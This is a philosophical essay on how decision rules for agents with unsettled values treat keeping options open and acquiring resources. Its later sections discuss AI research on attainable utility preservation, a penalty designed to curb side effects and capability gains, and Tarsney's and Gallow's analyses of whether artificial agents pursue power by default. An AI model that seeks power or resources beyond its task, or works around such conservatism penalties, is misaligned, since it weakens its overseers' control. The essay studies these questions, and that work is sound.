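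In the 1974 paper that introduced E-admissibility, Levi described his remaining test, the one for suspense, as favouring the E-admissible options that best preserve the others. By 1982 he thought it rarely mattered in gambling and other practical decisions. It fits inquiry more easily, because someone torn between two answers can accept that one or the other is right without choosing between them. But people can also keep options open in practical decisions, for example by paying deposits to hold places at both a law school and a conservatoire. The test can favour paying the deposits only if keeping both options open can itself be E-admissible.

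### What an open position is worth

Suppose the agent can pay c to keep plans A and B both available for a year, during which it will learn nothing and its values will not change. By the utility function with weight w, "wait, then A" is worth w − c, while A without waiting is worth w. Waiting also lowers the value of B by c, and lowers the value of tossing a coin between the plans from 0.5 to 0.5 − c. Maximality, E-admissibility, maximin and minimax regret therefore all forbid paying, however small c is. Levi's preserving test does not change this, because "wait, then A" has already failed his first test, E-admissibility. The preserving test matters here only if waiting is free, when it can break a tie.

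The case is different if the agent's values will settle during the year. Suppose w will settle at either 0.25, in which case the agent will follow B, or 0.75, in which case it will follow A. Either way, waiting is worth 0.75 − c according to the utility function the agent ends up with.

Suppose also that the settled function is the right standard for judging today's choice. The weights between 0.25 and 0.75 can then be read as how likely the agent's values are to settle each way. A weight of 0.5 means even odds, so committing to A now is worth half of 0.25 plus half of 0.75, or 0.5. Waiting has the same value by every function, so it behaves exactly like a generic resource with r = 0.75 − c.

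| Cost of waiting | Maximality | E-admissibility | E-admissibility, then Levi's preserving test | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 0.25 | Permits waiting | Permits waiting | Requires waiting | Requires waiting |
| Above 0.25, below 0.5 | Permits waiting | Forbids waiting | Forbids waiting | Requires waiting |
| Above 0.5 | Forbids waiting | Forbids waiting | Forbids waiting | Forbids waiting |

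At a cost of exactly 0.5, maximality still permits waiting and maximin is indifferent. An agent that was sure the odds were even would wait at any cost up to 0.25, which is also the highest cost at which E-admissibility permits waiting. Maximin requires waiting at any cost below 0.5, because committing to either plan might turn out to be worth only 0.25. Maximality and E-admissibility do not require waiting even when it is free, since the function with w = 0.75 ranks plan A equal to waiting. Levi's preserving test adds that requirement.

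All of this depends on letting the settled function judge. If a year of sitting in on lectures and rehearsals teaches the person what each career is like, that seems right. It seems wrong if their values will settle because a persuasive recruiter gets to them first. In that case the present functions have a better claim to judge, and if the recruiters are equally likely to succeed, the function with weight w values waiting at

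0.5 × w + 0.5 × (1 − w) − c = 0.5 − c.

Waiting here amounts to paying a fee for a coin toss. E-admissibility forbids paying anything to wait. Maximality permits paying up to 0.25, and maximin requires waiting when the fee is below 0.25. If the agent can toss a coin for free today, maximality and maximin also forbid paying to wait.

Unsettled beliefs are less of a problem. If w is the probability of an event, and the agent will learn whether the event's true chance is 0.25 or 0.75, then every admissible probability function already gives waiting an expected value of 0.75 − c. The agent doesn't need to decide whether to defer to its later self, because its later self will know more.

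### Cautious deferral and its price

Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, examine a rule they call cautious deferral: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Their agent has two preference relations over menus, one for its considered judgements, which may be incomplete, and a complete one for its choices. The agent chooses according to its judgements where they rank the menus, and follows cautious deferral where they don't. Under a natural formal version of the rule, an agent that cannot rank two menus considers the menu that combines them at least as good as either.

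Pejsachowicz and Toussaert assume that preferences satisfy independence and continuity, as most work on choosing between menus does. Independence means that a preference for one menu over another survives when the agent mixes both with a third in the same proportion. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference between menus that are almost the same. Under these assumptions, an agent that is even slightly undecided must prefer flexibility everywhere, so adding an option never makes any menu worse, including menus about which the agent was never undecided.

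For example, a person might prefer not to see cake on the lunch menu, because it tempts them, and be unsure how much a place at the conservatoire would add to a place at the law school. A lottery decides whether they will face the lunch menu or the career menu. The larger version of the lottery has cake on the lunch menu and the conservatoire on the career menu, and the smaller version has neither.

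By independence, the harm from the cake and the benefit from the extra place count in proportion to their chances. The person is undecided about what the extra place is worth, and their choices reflect an average of the values they take seriously. We can adjust the chances until the harm only just outweighs the benefit on that average, so the person chooses the smaller version. But some of those values make the place worth more than the average does, and by them the larger version is better. The person is therefore in doubt between the two versions, and cautious deferral favours the larger one, which contradicts their choice.

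The contradiction disappears only if every admissible way of valuing menus trades off all possible additions at the same rate. In that case, these valuations all rank menus alike, so the person had nothing to be undecided about. An agent that disliked every kind of addition would still face the contradiction, because cautious deferral would require it to combine any two menus it could not rank.

Pejsachowicz and Toussaert see the result as showing a tension between deferring out of indecision and avoiding temptation. It can also be used to argue against deferring whenever one is in doubt. Someone who keeps both career options open and also asks the waiter to take the cake away does not seem confused. The conflict comes from applying the deferral rule to every doubtful comparison, including contrived lotteries that combine lunch with a career. A person who deferred only over careers would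 avoid this conflict.

The conclusion also gives only limited support for acquiring resources. It implies that a larger menu is at least as good as a smaller one, but not how much the agent should pay for it. If the agent's values will never settle, the earlier calculation still applies, and the agent should pay nothing to hold both places.

Koida (2018), in *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, specifies more precisely which additions improve a menu. Someone who doesn't know what the weather will be may want to pack both sunscreen and an umbrella, and Koida's agent keeps options open in the same way because it is unsure of its later tastes. Adding an option strictly improves a menu exactly when no option already on the menu, and no random mixture of those options, is at least as good as the new one by every admissible function. Koida proves that,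 given this and some standard conditions, the agent values a menu by finding the value of its best option under each admissible function and combining those values. The functions behind the agent's indecision are also the ones it treats as its possible future tastes.

In the two-plan example, adding B to a menu that contains only A improves the menu, because some utility functions rank B higher. Adding R to a menu that contains both plans improves it only when r is above 0.5. At r = 0.4, a coin toss between the plans is better than R, so adding R doesn't help. An agent of this kind therefore acquires only options that it might later have reason to use.

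### The burden of a larger menu

Deferral makes sense if the agent expects to be able to rank its options later. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, consider an agent that does not expect this, either because its options are impossible to compare or because it foresees that it will still be unable to compare them when it must choose. Such an agent gains nothing by waiting, and may find it unpleasant to face options it cannot rank. The paper mentions the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz must choose which of her two children will live, a choice she would surely have preferred not to have.

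Arlegi and colleagues define two forms of this aversion. An agent with *intrinsic* aversion considers a menu worse whenever a new option is incomparable with anything already on it. An agent with *instrumental* aversion minds incomparability only among options it might choose. For example, a vegetarian with instrumental aversion who cannot rank chicken against turkey does not mind both being on a menu with a vegetarian dish, but may be bothered by a second vegetarian dish that they cannot rank against the first.

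The two forms can disagree about a resource gain. Let A+ be plan A with a bonus so small that at least one utility function does not rank A+ above B, and let r be strictly between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Menu | New option | Intrinsic aversion | Instrumental aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | Better | Better |
| A | B | Worse | Worse |
| A, B | R | Worse | Worse |
| A, B | A+ | Worse | Better |
| A+, B | A | Worse | No change |

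In the fourth row, a bursary for the law course becomes available to someone who has places at both the law school and the conservatoire. The bursary improves the law course according to every utility function, but it makes the menu worse under intrinsic aversion because the person cannot rank law with the bursary against music. Instrumental aversion gives the more sensible answer. Arlegi and colleagues note that intrinsic aversion can look odd on long menus, where a new option might count as a burden even though it is better than every other option except one that it cannot be ranked against. They think intrinsic aversion suits other cases, such as ranking a whole list of job candidates, where even the lower places matter.

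Aversion of either form counts against keeping options open, since an agent who holds both places has to live with a choice they cannot make. But it is a weaker reason to commit early than it seems, because a person deciding whether to give up the conservatoire is already comparing it with law. They avoid the comparison only if someone else decides or the second offer never arrives. Waiting can still prolong the discomfort, which we can subtract from the value of waiting. If the agent's values will settle and the discomfort lowers that value by 0.1, E-admissibility permits paying deposits worth up to 0.15 instead of 0.25.

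If the agent's values will never settle, giving something up to wait is a mistake even without the discomfort, and the discomfort makes it a worse one. Arlegi and colleagues divide the cases similarly. Their model draws on Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, which may yet be resolved, and assertive incompleteness, which is final. In it, an agent can both value flexibility and be averse to incomparable options, which they contrast with the impossibility that Pejsachowicz and Toussaert found.

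Deferral is an unreliable sign of unsettled values, because people may also put off choosing when none of the options is attractive or there are too many to consider (Gerasimou 2016, *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*).

### Staying put

Bewley proposed a different default in 1986, when he added an assumption of inertia to his model of preference with a credal set: the agent keeps its status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability function in the set. The same rule works for a set of utility functions. If s is the status quo, the agent may move to X only if

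u(X) > u(s) for every admissible u.

An agent that starts with plan A switches to R only if r is above 0.75, and an agent that starts with R switches to plan A only if r is below 0.25. For any r in between, each keeps what it has, even if the two agents have the same values. Maximality permits either choice in this range, so inertia is a way of choosing among maximal options that favours the one the agent started with.

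An agent that follows inertia will always accept a bonus, such as a bursary when it already holds plan A, and will accept one such gain after another. The best argument for the rule is that every move the agent makes is an improvement by all of its utility functions, so as long as its values stay the same, no series of moves can leave it worse off than it began by any of them.

Inertia favours the status quo even when it is risky, whereas Levi's security test favours the safer option whether or not it is the status quo. If Miss Julie has no bet, both rules forbid her to buy one at a price of 0.5. If she already owns the bet and someone offers her 0.5 for it, selling is a gain by some of her probabilities and a loss by others, so inertia requires her to keep it. The security test favours selling, because the bet might pay nothing and the money is certain.

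Much therefore depends on the starting point. A student with an offer from a law school might regard the place as the status quo. But if the offer will lapse on Friday, doing nothing leaves the student without a place. Plan A, plan B and a moderately good resource are all better by every utility function than having nothing, which is worth 0, so inertia permits a move to any of them and does not help the student choose. When the agent holds none of the options, inertia may not narrow the choice any further than maximality does.

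### Where staying put and keeping options open conflict

Both policies sound cautious and respond to the same disagreement among the functions, but they can recommend opposite actions. Suppose again that the agent's values will settle at 0.25 or 0.75 and that outcomes are judged by the settled function, so an open position is worth 0.75 − c. An agent that holds only the law place can pay c to hold the conservatoire place as well. Under the function with w = 0.75, law alone is worth 0.75, so any payment is a loss and inertia forbids it. Under the function with w = 0.25, law alone is worth only 0.25. Since music alone is not an option here, the open position is E-admissible at any cost up to 0.5. Levi's preserving test therefore favours paying up to 0.5, and maximin requires paying any cost below 0.5.

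Now suppose the agent already holds both places and must pay c to renew them. If it gives up the conservatoire, it is left with law, which is worth only 0.25 if its values settle the other way. Committing to law is better by every function only if c is above 0.5, and the same is true of committing to music. If renewal counts as the status quo, an agent that follows the inertia rule will therefore keep renewing at any c up to 0.5. At c = 0.3, it would pay to keep both places open, even though it would refuse to pay the same amount for that position if it didn't already have it. An expected-utility maximiser who thought the odds even would refuse in both cases, because waiting is worth only 0.25 to it.

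The same conflict arises with generic resources that the agent can later exchange for a plan. Suppose the warehouse job pays enough to fund either course a year from now, so the job is an open position and c is the value lost by waiting a year. A person who follows cautious deferral has a reason to take the job. A person who already has the law place and follows inertia does not take it, because the year is a loss under the utility function most favourable to law. Whether someone with unsettled values seeks money may then depend on which kind of caution they adopt and on what they already have.

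### Penalising gains as well as losses

Research on AI has produced a method that resembles both policies and departs from them over resources. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced it in 2019 in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They wanted to prevent AI systems from causing harmful side effects that a designer had not thought to forbid. The system has a main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which designers can generate at random. Before each action, it estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal after taking the action and how well it could do so after doing nothing. In simplified form, it then scores the action by

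task reward − λ × (average size of the change in ability across the auxiliary goals),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The comparison with doing nothing resembles inertia, and the penalty for lost abilities favours keeping options open. But the formula ignores the direction of each change, so it also penalises the system for becoming more capable. Suppose the auxiliary goals are u1 and u2, and doing nothing leaves both plans available, so the system could achieve a value of 1 on either goal. Committing to plan A reduces what it could achieve on u2 from 1 to 0, an average change of 0.5. A resource that raised both achievable values by 0.1 would produce an average change of 0.1. With λ = 1, the system would take this resource only if it added at least 0.1 to task reward.

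An agent following inertia would accept the same resource, and one following cautious deferral would favour any options it added. This method differs because its auxiliary goals are not admissible utility functions. They only measure how much an action changes what the system can do, and do not represent what it values. The designers worry that they may have specified the main task badly, in which case a large gain in general ability would let the system do more damage. Unlike inertia, the method gives no single goal a veto, and a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty.

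The first experiments used small grid worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method to larger, randomly generated environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die according to simple rules. With only one randomly generated auxiliary goal, the system completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. Turner and other colleagues later adapted the underlying idea to define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals.

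## Whether more options are better by every admissible function

By definition, a bonus raises the value of a plan according to every admissible utility function. Whether money, energy or influence ever does this is a separate question. One argument that they do starts from the premises that someone with more money can usually do everything they could do before and more, and that extra options seem harmless according to any utility function.

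In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney turns this idea into theorems about agents with a single utility function. The theorems extend to agents with several functions, but the results then depend on whether the agent compares positions, which leave later choices open, or plans, which settle them.

### Comparing positions by the lotteries they offer

A position is a point at which the agent still has choices to make. Each strategy it could follow from there produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. Tarsney describes a position by the set of all the lotteries the agent could produce from it. The agent may randomise between strategies, so the set contains every mixture of its members. For an agent that will go on maximising u, the value of a position is

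V(position) = the highest expected utility, by u, of any lottery in its set.

Suppose a student could end up in law, in music or in neither. With few savings, each outcome has at least a 20% chance whatever the student does, and the student can distribute the remaining 40% among them. With more savings, each outcome has at least a 10% chance, and the student can distribute the remaining 70%. The student can therefore give a favourite outcome a 60% chance with few savings and an 80% chance with more.

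The large position *includes* the small one, since every lottery available with few savings is also available with more. It is also an *interior expansion*, because the extra savings let the student take any lottery in the small position and move a little probability from any outcome to any other. A voucher that only law schools accept would give inclusion without interior expansion. It could raise the highest possible chance of law but not of music, so it would not raise the highest achievable expected utility under a function that assigns value only to music.

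If a larger position includes every lottery in a smaller one, it is at least as good by every utility function, because the lottery that the function ranks highest in the smaller position is still available. The larger position is also strictly better by some utility functions. Take any lottery that only the larger position offers. Because the smaller position's set of lotteries is closed and convex, a hyperplane can separate it from that lottery, and the hyperplane's normal vector gives a utility function that ranks the lottery above everything in the smaller set.

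An interior expansion is strictly better by every utility function u that is not constant (that is, does not give all outcomes the same utility). Let l be a lottery in the smaller position that maximises expected utility under u. In the larger position, the agent can shift a little of l's probability from an outcome with lower utility to one with higher utility. The resulting lottery has higher expected utility than l, and so higher than anything in the smaller position.

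Tarsney uses these results to predict the choices of an agent whose utility function is drawn at random. The draw treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible functions, and has no chance of producing a constant one. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that strictly includes the alternative, and certain to choose an interior expansion.

### From one function to a set

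Each proof holds for any single utility function, so it holds for every function in a set. The verdicts below combine this with the definitions of the rules. Suppose the student's functions value law at w, music at 1 − w and neither at 0, where w ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Under each function, a position is worth as much as the best lottery available from it.

| Weight w on law | Small position | Large position |
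|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

The large position is better by every function, so maximality and E-admissibility both require it. Minimax regret does too, because the large position has no regret by any function. Maximin also requires it, because the function that gives the large position its lowest score gives the small position an even lower one, so the small position's lowest score is lower. This holds on any scale, as long as the set of functions is closed and bounded.

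Interval dominance is the exception. It permits both positions because the lowest value of the large one, 0.45, is below the highest value of the small one, 0.50.

Some verdicts would also change if the set included a constant function. Maximality and E-admissibility would both permit the small position, because a constant function scores the two positions equally.

Tarsney points out that an agent may also be willing to give something up or take a risk for an expansion. Suppose that trying to reach the large position carries a chance p of ending up in neither career, which is worth 0. By the function with w = 0.5, the attempt is worthwhile if 0.45 × (1 − p) is more than 0.40, so p must be below about 11%. By the functions with w = 0.25 and w = 0.75, p must be below 20%. Maximality therefore requires the attempt when p is below about 11%, permits either choice when p is between about 11%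 and 20%, and forbids the attempt when p is above 20%.

These scores assume that the student will make later choices by the same function used to score the position. The large position is worth 0.625 by the function with w = 0.25 because the student would use the savings to pursue music, and the same by the function with w = 0.75 because the student would use them to pursue law. This assumption is reasonable if the student's values will settle and the settled function is the right one to evaluate the position by, as with an open position. It is less reasonable if the student will still be torn when spending the money, and might then depart from the plan that made the position look attractive.

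### Comparing plans instead

A plan fixes every later choice, so it leads to a single lottery, and every admissible function is applied to that same lottery. The menu now contains all the lotteries in the large position, including those the student could have had with few savings. A rule that forbids every lottery in the small position requires the expansion.

In the student's case, maximality forbids all of them. Starting from any lottery in the small position, the student can use the extra savings to take 10 percentage points from "neither" and add 5 each to law and music. By the function with weight w, this is a gain of

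0.05 × w + 0.05 × (1 − w) = 0.05.

Maximality therefore requires the student to use the savings, although it does not determine which career they should mainly support.

In general, if the set of utility functions is closed and bounded, some change is an improvement according to every function in the set exactly when no weighted average of the functions is constant.

Suppose first that some average of the admissible utility functions gives every outcome the same utility. Moving probability between outcomes then doesn't change expected utility under that average. But a change that raised expected utility under every admissible function would also raise it under any average of them, so no such change is possible.

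Now suppose that no average of the functions is constant. We can subtract a number from each function so that its values across the outcomes sum to zero, without changing its preferences. Each function is then a point in space with one coordinate for each outcome, and a constant function would be at the origin. The averages form a closed convex set that does not contain the origin. Let c be the point in this set nearest to the origin. Every function then lies on or beyond the flat boundary that passes through c at right angles to the line from the origin to c. It is therefore an improvement by every function to change each outcome's probability in proportion to its value in c, raising it where that value is positive and lowering it where it is negative. An interior expansion makes this change available if it is small enough.

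For the student, c comes from the function with w = 0.5, and it gives the same change as above, from "neither" to equal amounts of law and music. The condition does not require the functions to have a common scale, because multiplying one function by ten changes which weights produce a constant average, but not whether such weights exist.

Two opposed functions, u and −u, break the condition because their equally weighted average is zero everywhere. For example, suppose one member of a two-person committee wants a dam built, the other wants it stopped, and neither cares about anything else. Each would like the committee to have a larger budget if they could decide how to spend it. But any use of the money that changes the probability of the dam being built is worse by one of their two functions. Maximality therefore permits every plan, including all those the committee could have followed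 without the money.

The functions don't have to be opposites. Suppose the student also takes seriously a function that values a quiet life with neither career at 1 and each career at 0. If the functions for law, music and the quiet life get equal weights, every outcome is worth one third. Moving probability from one outcome to another then always makes an outcome that one of the functions favours less likely.

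E-admissibility still requires the expansion in these cases if no function in the set is constant. The lotteries that a non-constant function ranks highest are only at the edge of the large position, and after an interior expansion no part of the small position touches that edge, so no lottery in the small position is best by any function in the set. Under this rule, the dam committee may choose either side but must use its budget to do as much as it can for that side.

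Adding the averages of the two members' functions to the admissible set reverses this verdict. The average that weights both functions equally gives every outcome the same utility, so every plan ties for best by it, and E-admissibility permits them all.

| Admissible functions | Maximality, comparing positions | Maximality, comparing plans | E-admissibility, comparing plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and music, w from 0.25 to 0.75 | Requires the expansion | Requires it | Requires it |
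| For and against the dam | Requires it | Permits it | Requires it |
| For and against the dam, with all averages | Permits it | Permits it | Permits it |

Levi's argument for including averages looks weak here. The constant function represents complete indifference about the dam, which neither member feels. But E-admissibility without the averages is also hard to accept, because it forbids the committee from keeping the status quo when its members cannot agree on any improvement.

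Maximin and minimax regret are more favourable to this compromise. If each member's function runs from 0 to 1, an even chance of the dam is worth 0.5 by both functions, and any change to that chance lowers one of those values. Maximin therefore permits the committee to do without the extra money when it can already arrange an even chance. Minimax regret favours the midpoint between the lowest and highest chances that the money would make possible, so it permits the committee to do without the money only if it can already arrange that midpoint. If the money would allow any chance from 0.3 to 1, for example, the midpoint is 0.65. When there is a common improvement, as in the student's case, both rules require the expansion because they choose only maximal options.

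Most people's values probably satisfy the condition, because people torn between careers or causes are usually still sure that some outcomes are bad. Money that makes illness or destitution less likely can then be an improvement by every admissible function, even if no way of spending it on the person's larger ambitions would be. The argument is weaker for a group whose members want opposite things, or for an agent whose goals we know nothing about.

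### Positions that cannot be ranked

Real choices usually close off some options as they open others, and Tarsney accepts that real agents will rarely if ever face two positions where one includes the other. For example, moving to the city might give a musician more orchestras to play in but make it impossible to live near family.

One way to compare more positions is to consider only how much influence the agent has, not which outcomes it can influence. In this looser sense, one position is at least as powerful as another if it includes all the other's options once the outcomes in those options are suitably relabelled. An agent with a random utility function is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, but not always more likely. Suppose the first position offers only a lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. The second offers a choice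 between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second position includes the first position's lottery once outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped. But both lotteries in the second position give outcome 2 a higher chance and outcome 1 a lower chance than the first position does, so the agent chooses the second position only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which has probability 1/2.

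Tarsney proves that the agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger position if the smaller one, once relabelled, lies in its interior. This result holds on average over random utility functions. A particular agent's functions may treat the outcomes very differently, so relabelling law as music could turn a gain into a loss. Maximality therefore need not require the agent to choose a position that is larger in this sense. Maximin does require it in the interior case if the agent's set of functions is closed and bounded, contains every relabelling of each of its functions, and has no constant member. Relabelling the outcomes then leaves a position's lowest value unchanged.

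No complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case. Tarsney's proof compares two positions. In the three-outcome case, an agent in the first position can remove one outcome, which leaves a 1/2 chance of each of the others. An agent in the second can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, which leaves a 1/5 chance of each of the others.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Remove one | Boost one |
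|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Under the first function, all outcomes but one are good, so the ability to avoid the bad one is worth the most. Under the second, only one outcome is good, so the ability to promote it is worth more. Agents with random utility functions would nearly always choose to remove an outcome if nearly all those functions were of the first kind, and to boost one if nearly all were of the second. We cannot infer which kind is more common from our ignorance of the agent's goals.

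An option can score higher on a numerical measure of power and still be worse by some utility functions. Tarsney considers a measure that averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. With three outcomes, this measure is about 0.69 for removing an outcome and 0.65 for boosting one, but an agent with the utilities 1, 0 and 0 would choose the boost.

An agent whose set contains both functions has the same problem even if we know its values perfectly. Neither position is better by both functions, so maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance permit either. On the scale in the table, maximin requires the boost, whose lowest value is 0.6, and minimax regret requires the removal, whose largest regret is 0.1. The disagreement doesn't depend on the two functions being opposites. Replacing the second function with utilities of 0, 1 and 0 gives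 the same four values, although no average of that function with the first is constant.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids the difficulty because it includes every other position. It is worth between 0.5 and 0.75 by the student's functions. If each function scores a position by the best outcome available from it, maximality requires the student to leave the small position for absolute power whenever the risk of total failure is below 20%, compared with 11% for the larger savings. Tarsney notes that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so his results are most informative about agents that have a good chance of getting it. They are less informative about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and closes off options such as a quiet life.

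The dam committee shows a limit to this argument too. Complete control over the dam is valuable by each utility function if the control will be used to maximise that function. But when the committee compares plans, maximality permits it to decline even complete control.

### What random desires do and do not favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a similar starting point. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, however useful one of them might look.

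The result is consistent with Tarsney's theorems, under which a random agent favours a position over any other that it includes. The result covers only one-off acts, each of which leads to a single lottery. The theorems compare positions from which the agent can still choose among several lotteries, and adding lotteries to a position can never lower the value of the best one.

Tarsney and Gallow also describe outcomes differently, which affects how often the theorems apply. In Tarsney's framework, the agent can reach the same outcome from either position. In the cases Gallow considers realistic, a full description of an outcome includes the choices that led to it. "Becoming a musician after ten years of saving" is therefore a different outcome from "becoming a musician straight away", and neither position offers all the outcomes available from the other. The agent may also care about the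 choices themselves. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to take time away from its calculations to gather resources.

Tarsney agrees that agents with preferences about their own actions would not be certain to choose any particular kind of position. But he suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so it may still choose power more often than not. This reply works better for an agent with one random utility function than for an agent with a set of admissible functions. If even one function in the set values a simple life above wealth, maximality does not require the agent to accept a gain in wealth. If that function ranks refusal best, E-admissibility also permits refusal.

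Gallow finds three biases in the choices of agents with random desires, but no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or cognitive enhancement.

If the agent's desires for the different possible worlds are independent draws from the same normal distribution, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results has a value close to the average, whereas an act with one certain result may be very good or very bad, so the certain act is more likely to be the best on a menu of three or more. In one illustration with three acts, the chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

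The same reasoning suggests that an option with many possible results is less likely to be E-admissible. Acquiring resources does not obviously leave less to chance, and Gallow thinks that an agent that enhances its own abilities might make its future less predictable.

The agent is also likely to preserve its desires in many simple cases, because if they changed, it might later choose something it now values less.

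The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow's example is an agent that sees a new prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the chance that the agent likes the first one best is one in ten, so it will probably wait.

This prediction is weaker for an agent with a set of functions. Suppose the agent has seven functions, each drawn independently at random, and scores waiting on each function by the best prize still available. Maximality requires waiting only if none of the seven ranks the first prize highest, which has a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 48%. It forbids waiting only if all seven rank the first prize highest, which has a probability of one in ten million. Real agents' functions are unlikely to be independent, but in general, adding functions makes the rule more likely to permit keeping options open and less likely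 to require it. If the agent compares plans instead, maximality requires waiting only when a single later prize, or a lottery over later prizes, is better than the first by all seven functions.

An agent that prefers more choices may not prefer safety. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. This is consistent with Tarsney's theorems because roulette leads to more choices but does not include everything the safe option offered, since an agent that plays once can no longer be certain of surviving.

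### Is the value of power trivial?

Gallow also objects that some definitions make it trivial that power is valuable. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, more of it is bound to be useful. But free birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena would also be useful in this sense, and nobody concludes that advanced AI systems will spend their time acquiring either.

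Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but have consequences. They imply that an agent will give something up or take some risk to get an interior expansion, and they bring several supposedly separate goals under one description. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could often produce the same lottery by doing nothing, so a surviving agent's options often include a destroyed agent's. An agent can ignore free information, so getting it never removes a lottery. Resources are harder to fit under this description, and Tarsney says that treating them as useful for any end involves "quite a bit of idealization".

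The reply is right that Tarsney's framework can distinguish savings from birthday candles. Candles make a difference only to outcomes that involve candles, so they are worth nothing by a utility function that is indifferent to those outcomes. The student's savings are worth at least 0.05 by every admissible function. But this is because the example stipulates that the savings give more control over all three outcomes, and the theorem cannot show that real savings do this.

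More options can also bring drawbacks. Gallow mentions the effort of choosing from a longer menu and the resentment of people who have fewer options. He says that becoming a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful from what an agent will pursue. The comparison can include these drawbacks. If extra options add 0.05 by one function and 0.125 by another, and their drawbacks subtract the same amount by both, the options are better overall by both only if that amount is less than 0.05.

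### When a gain might do harm

For an agent with one utility function and a credal set, a free option is harmless according to every credence in the set if nothing else changes, because the agent can ignore it and follow its old plan. But money and influence often change how other people behave, and then the old plan may have different results.

Suppose an organisation could raise more money. If this provokes no reaction, it gains 10 units of value. If it prompts a rival to expand, the organisation loses 30 on balance. With q as the probability of a reaction, the money is worth

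10 × (1 − q) − 30 × q = 10 − 40q.

If q ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 across the credal set, this value ranges from 6 to −6. Maximality and E-admissibility then permit the organisation either to raise the money or not to. Maximin forbids raising it if doing nothing is worth 0.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, defends a much more general version of this worry for impartial altruists, who care about an action's total consequences for everyone, everywhere. His argument has three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial altruist grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves would assign it a higher expected value. Second, we cannot form this expectation if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding of any action's total consequences is too coarse for this, partly because there are possibilities we have never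 thought of. He concludes that impartial altruism gives us no justification for preferring any action to any other.

Building capacity, such as by saving money or learning more before acting, may be an exception. DiGiovanni says that someone who accepts his first two premises might still defend saving resources until our epistemic situation is clearer. If the exception holds, gaining resources could be good by every credence even when nothing else is.

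*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a contribution to an online discussion of the argument, defends the exception. Its author thinks that such pervasive cluelessness conflicts with instrumental convergence, and finds it strange that even learning how to choose better would be no more justified than acting at random. The contribution quotes one of DiGiovanni's counterexamples, in which someone spends their free time investigating which interventions are robust instead of reflecting on virtue ethics. This could change which strategies they later notice and lead them to attempt something worse than they otherwise would have. The author replies that we can invent cases like this for any kind of learning, and that learning can be worthwhile even if our later selves are not perfect extensions of us. The author also concedes that knowledge is never really free, and that some agents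 with imprecise beliefs may pay to avoid it.

The size of the side effects matters more than whether we can imagine them. Suppose a gain has a direct benefit of g, and its side effects are worth anywhere from −s to s across the credal set. The gain is better than nothing by every credence only if g is greater than s. If a student cares about a career, the side effects of having savings are probably small compared with the benefit. But for someone who cares about everything that will ever happen, even a small influence on later events could matter more than the savings.

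DiGiovanni says that the argument for cluelessness applies to any very far-reaching value system, so an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible, anywhere in the universe, would be clueless too. An agent that wanted paperclips only in its own warehouse might not be.

Some critics respond that the consequences we are unaware of should cancel out, since we do not know which way they point. That would make s zero and restore the case for resources. DiGiovanni objects that discovering one new consequence would change our view of the others and break the symmetry. This is a reason to doubt that the unknown effects balance exactly, but the case against saving depends on how wide their range is, which the objection doesn't establish. An agent that keeps its money private and can still spend it tomorrow has removed many of the ways the gain could do harm. The remaining ones are opportunities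 that lapse in the meantime and changes in what the agent later wants or notices.

One can first check what an agent would lose by having a real resource. If the agent has a reason to refuse it even when it comes with no obligations and can be left unused, the resource does not simply add options. For an agent that will remain undecided between its utility functions, a stricter test is whether the resource has at least one use that is an improvement by all of them. Reducing the chance of an outcome that every function ranks as bad would pass this test, but paying for either side's campaign over the dam would not.

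Other evidence has to come from outside the agent. Gallow calls for empirical work on what AI systems will want, which would show whether they are averse to acquiring things. For side effects, the useful evidence is how often similar gains have provoked harmful reactions. In the organisation's case, if this evidence kept q below 0.25, the money would be better than nothing by every credence. For consequences nobody has thought of yet, DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have often discovered considerations that changed their conclusions, to see which methods hold up as such discoveries become more frequent.

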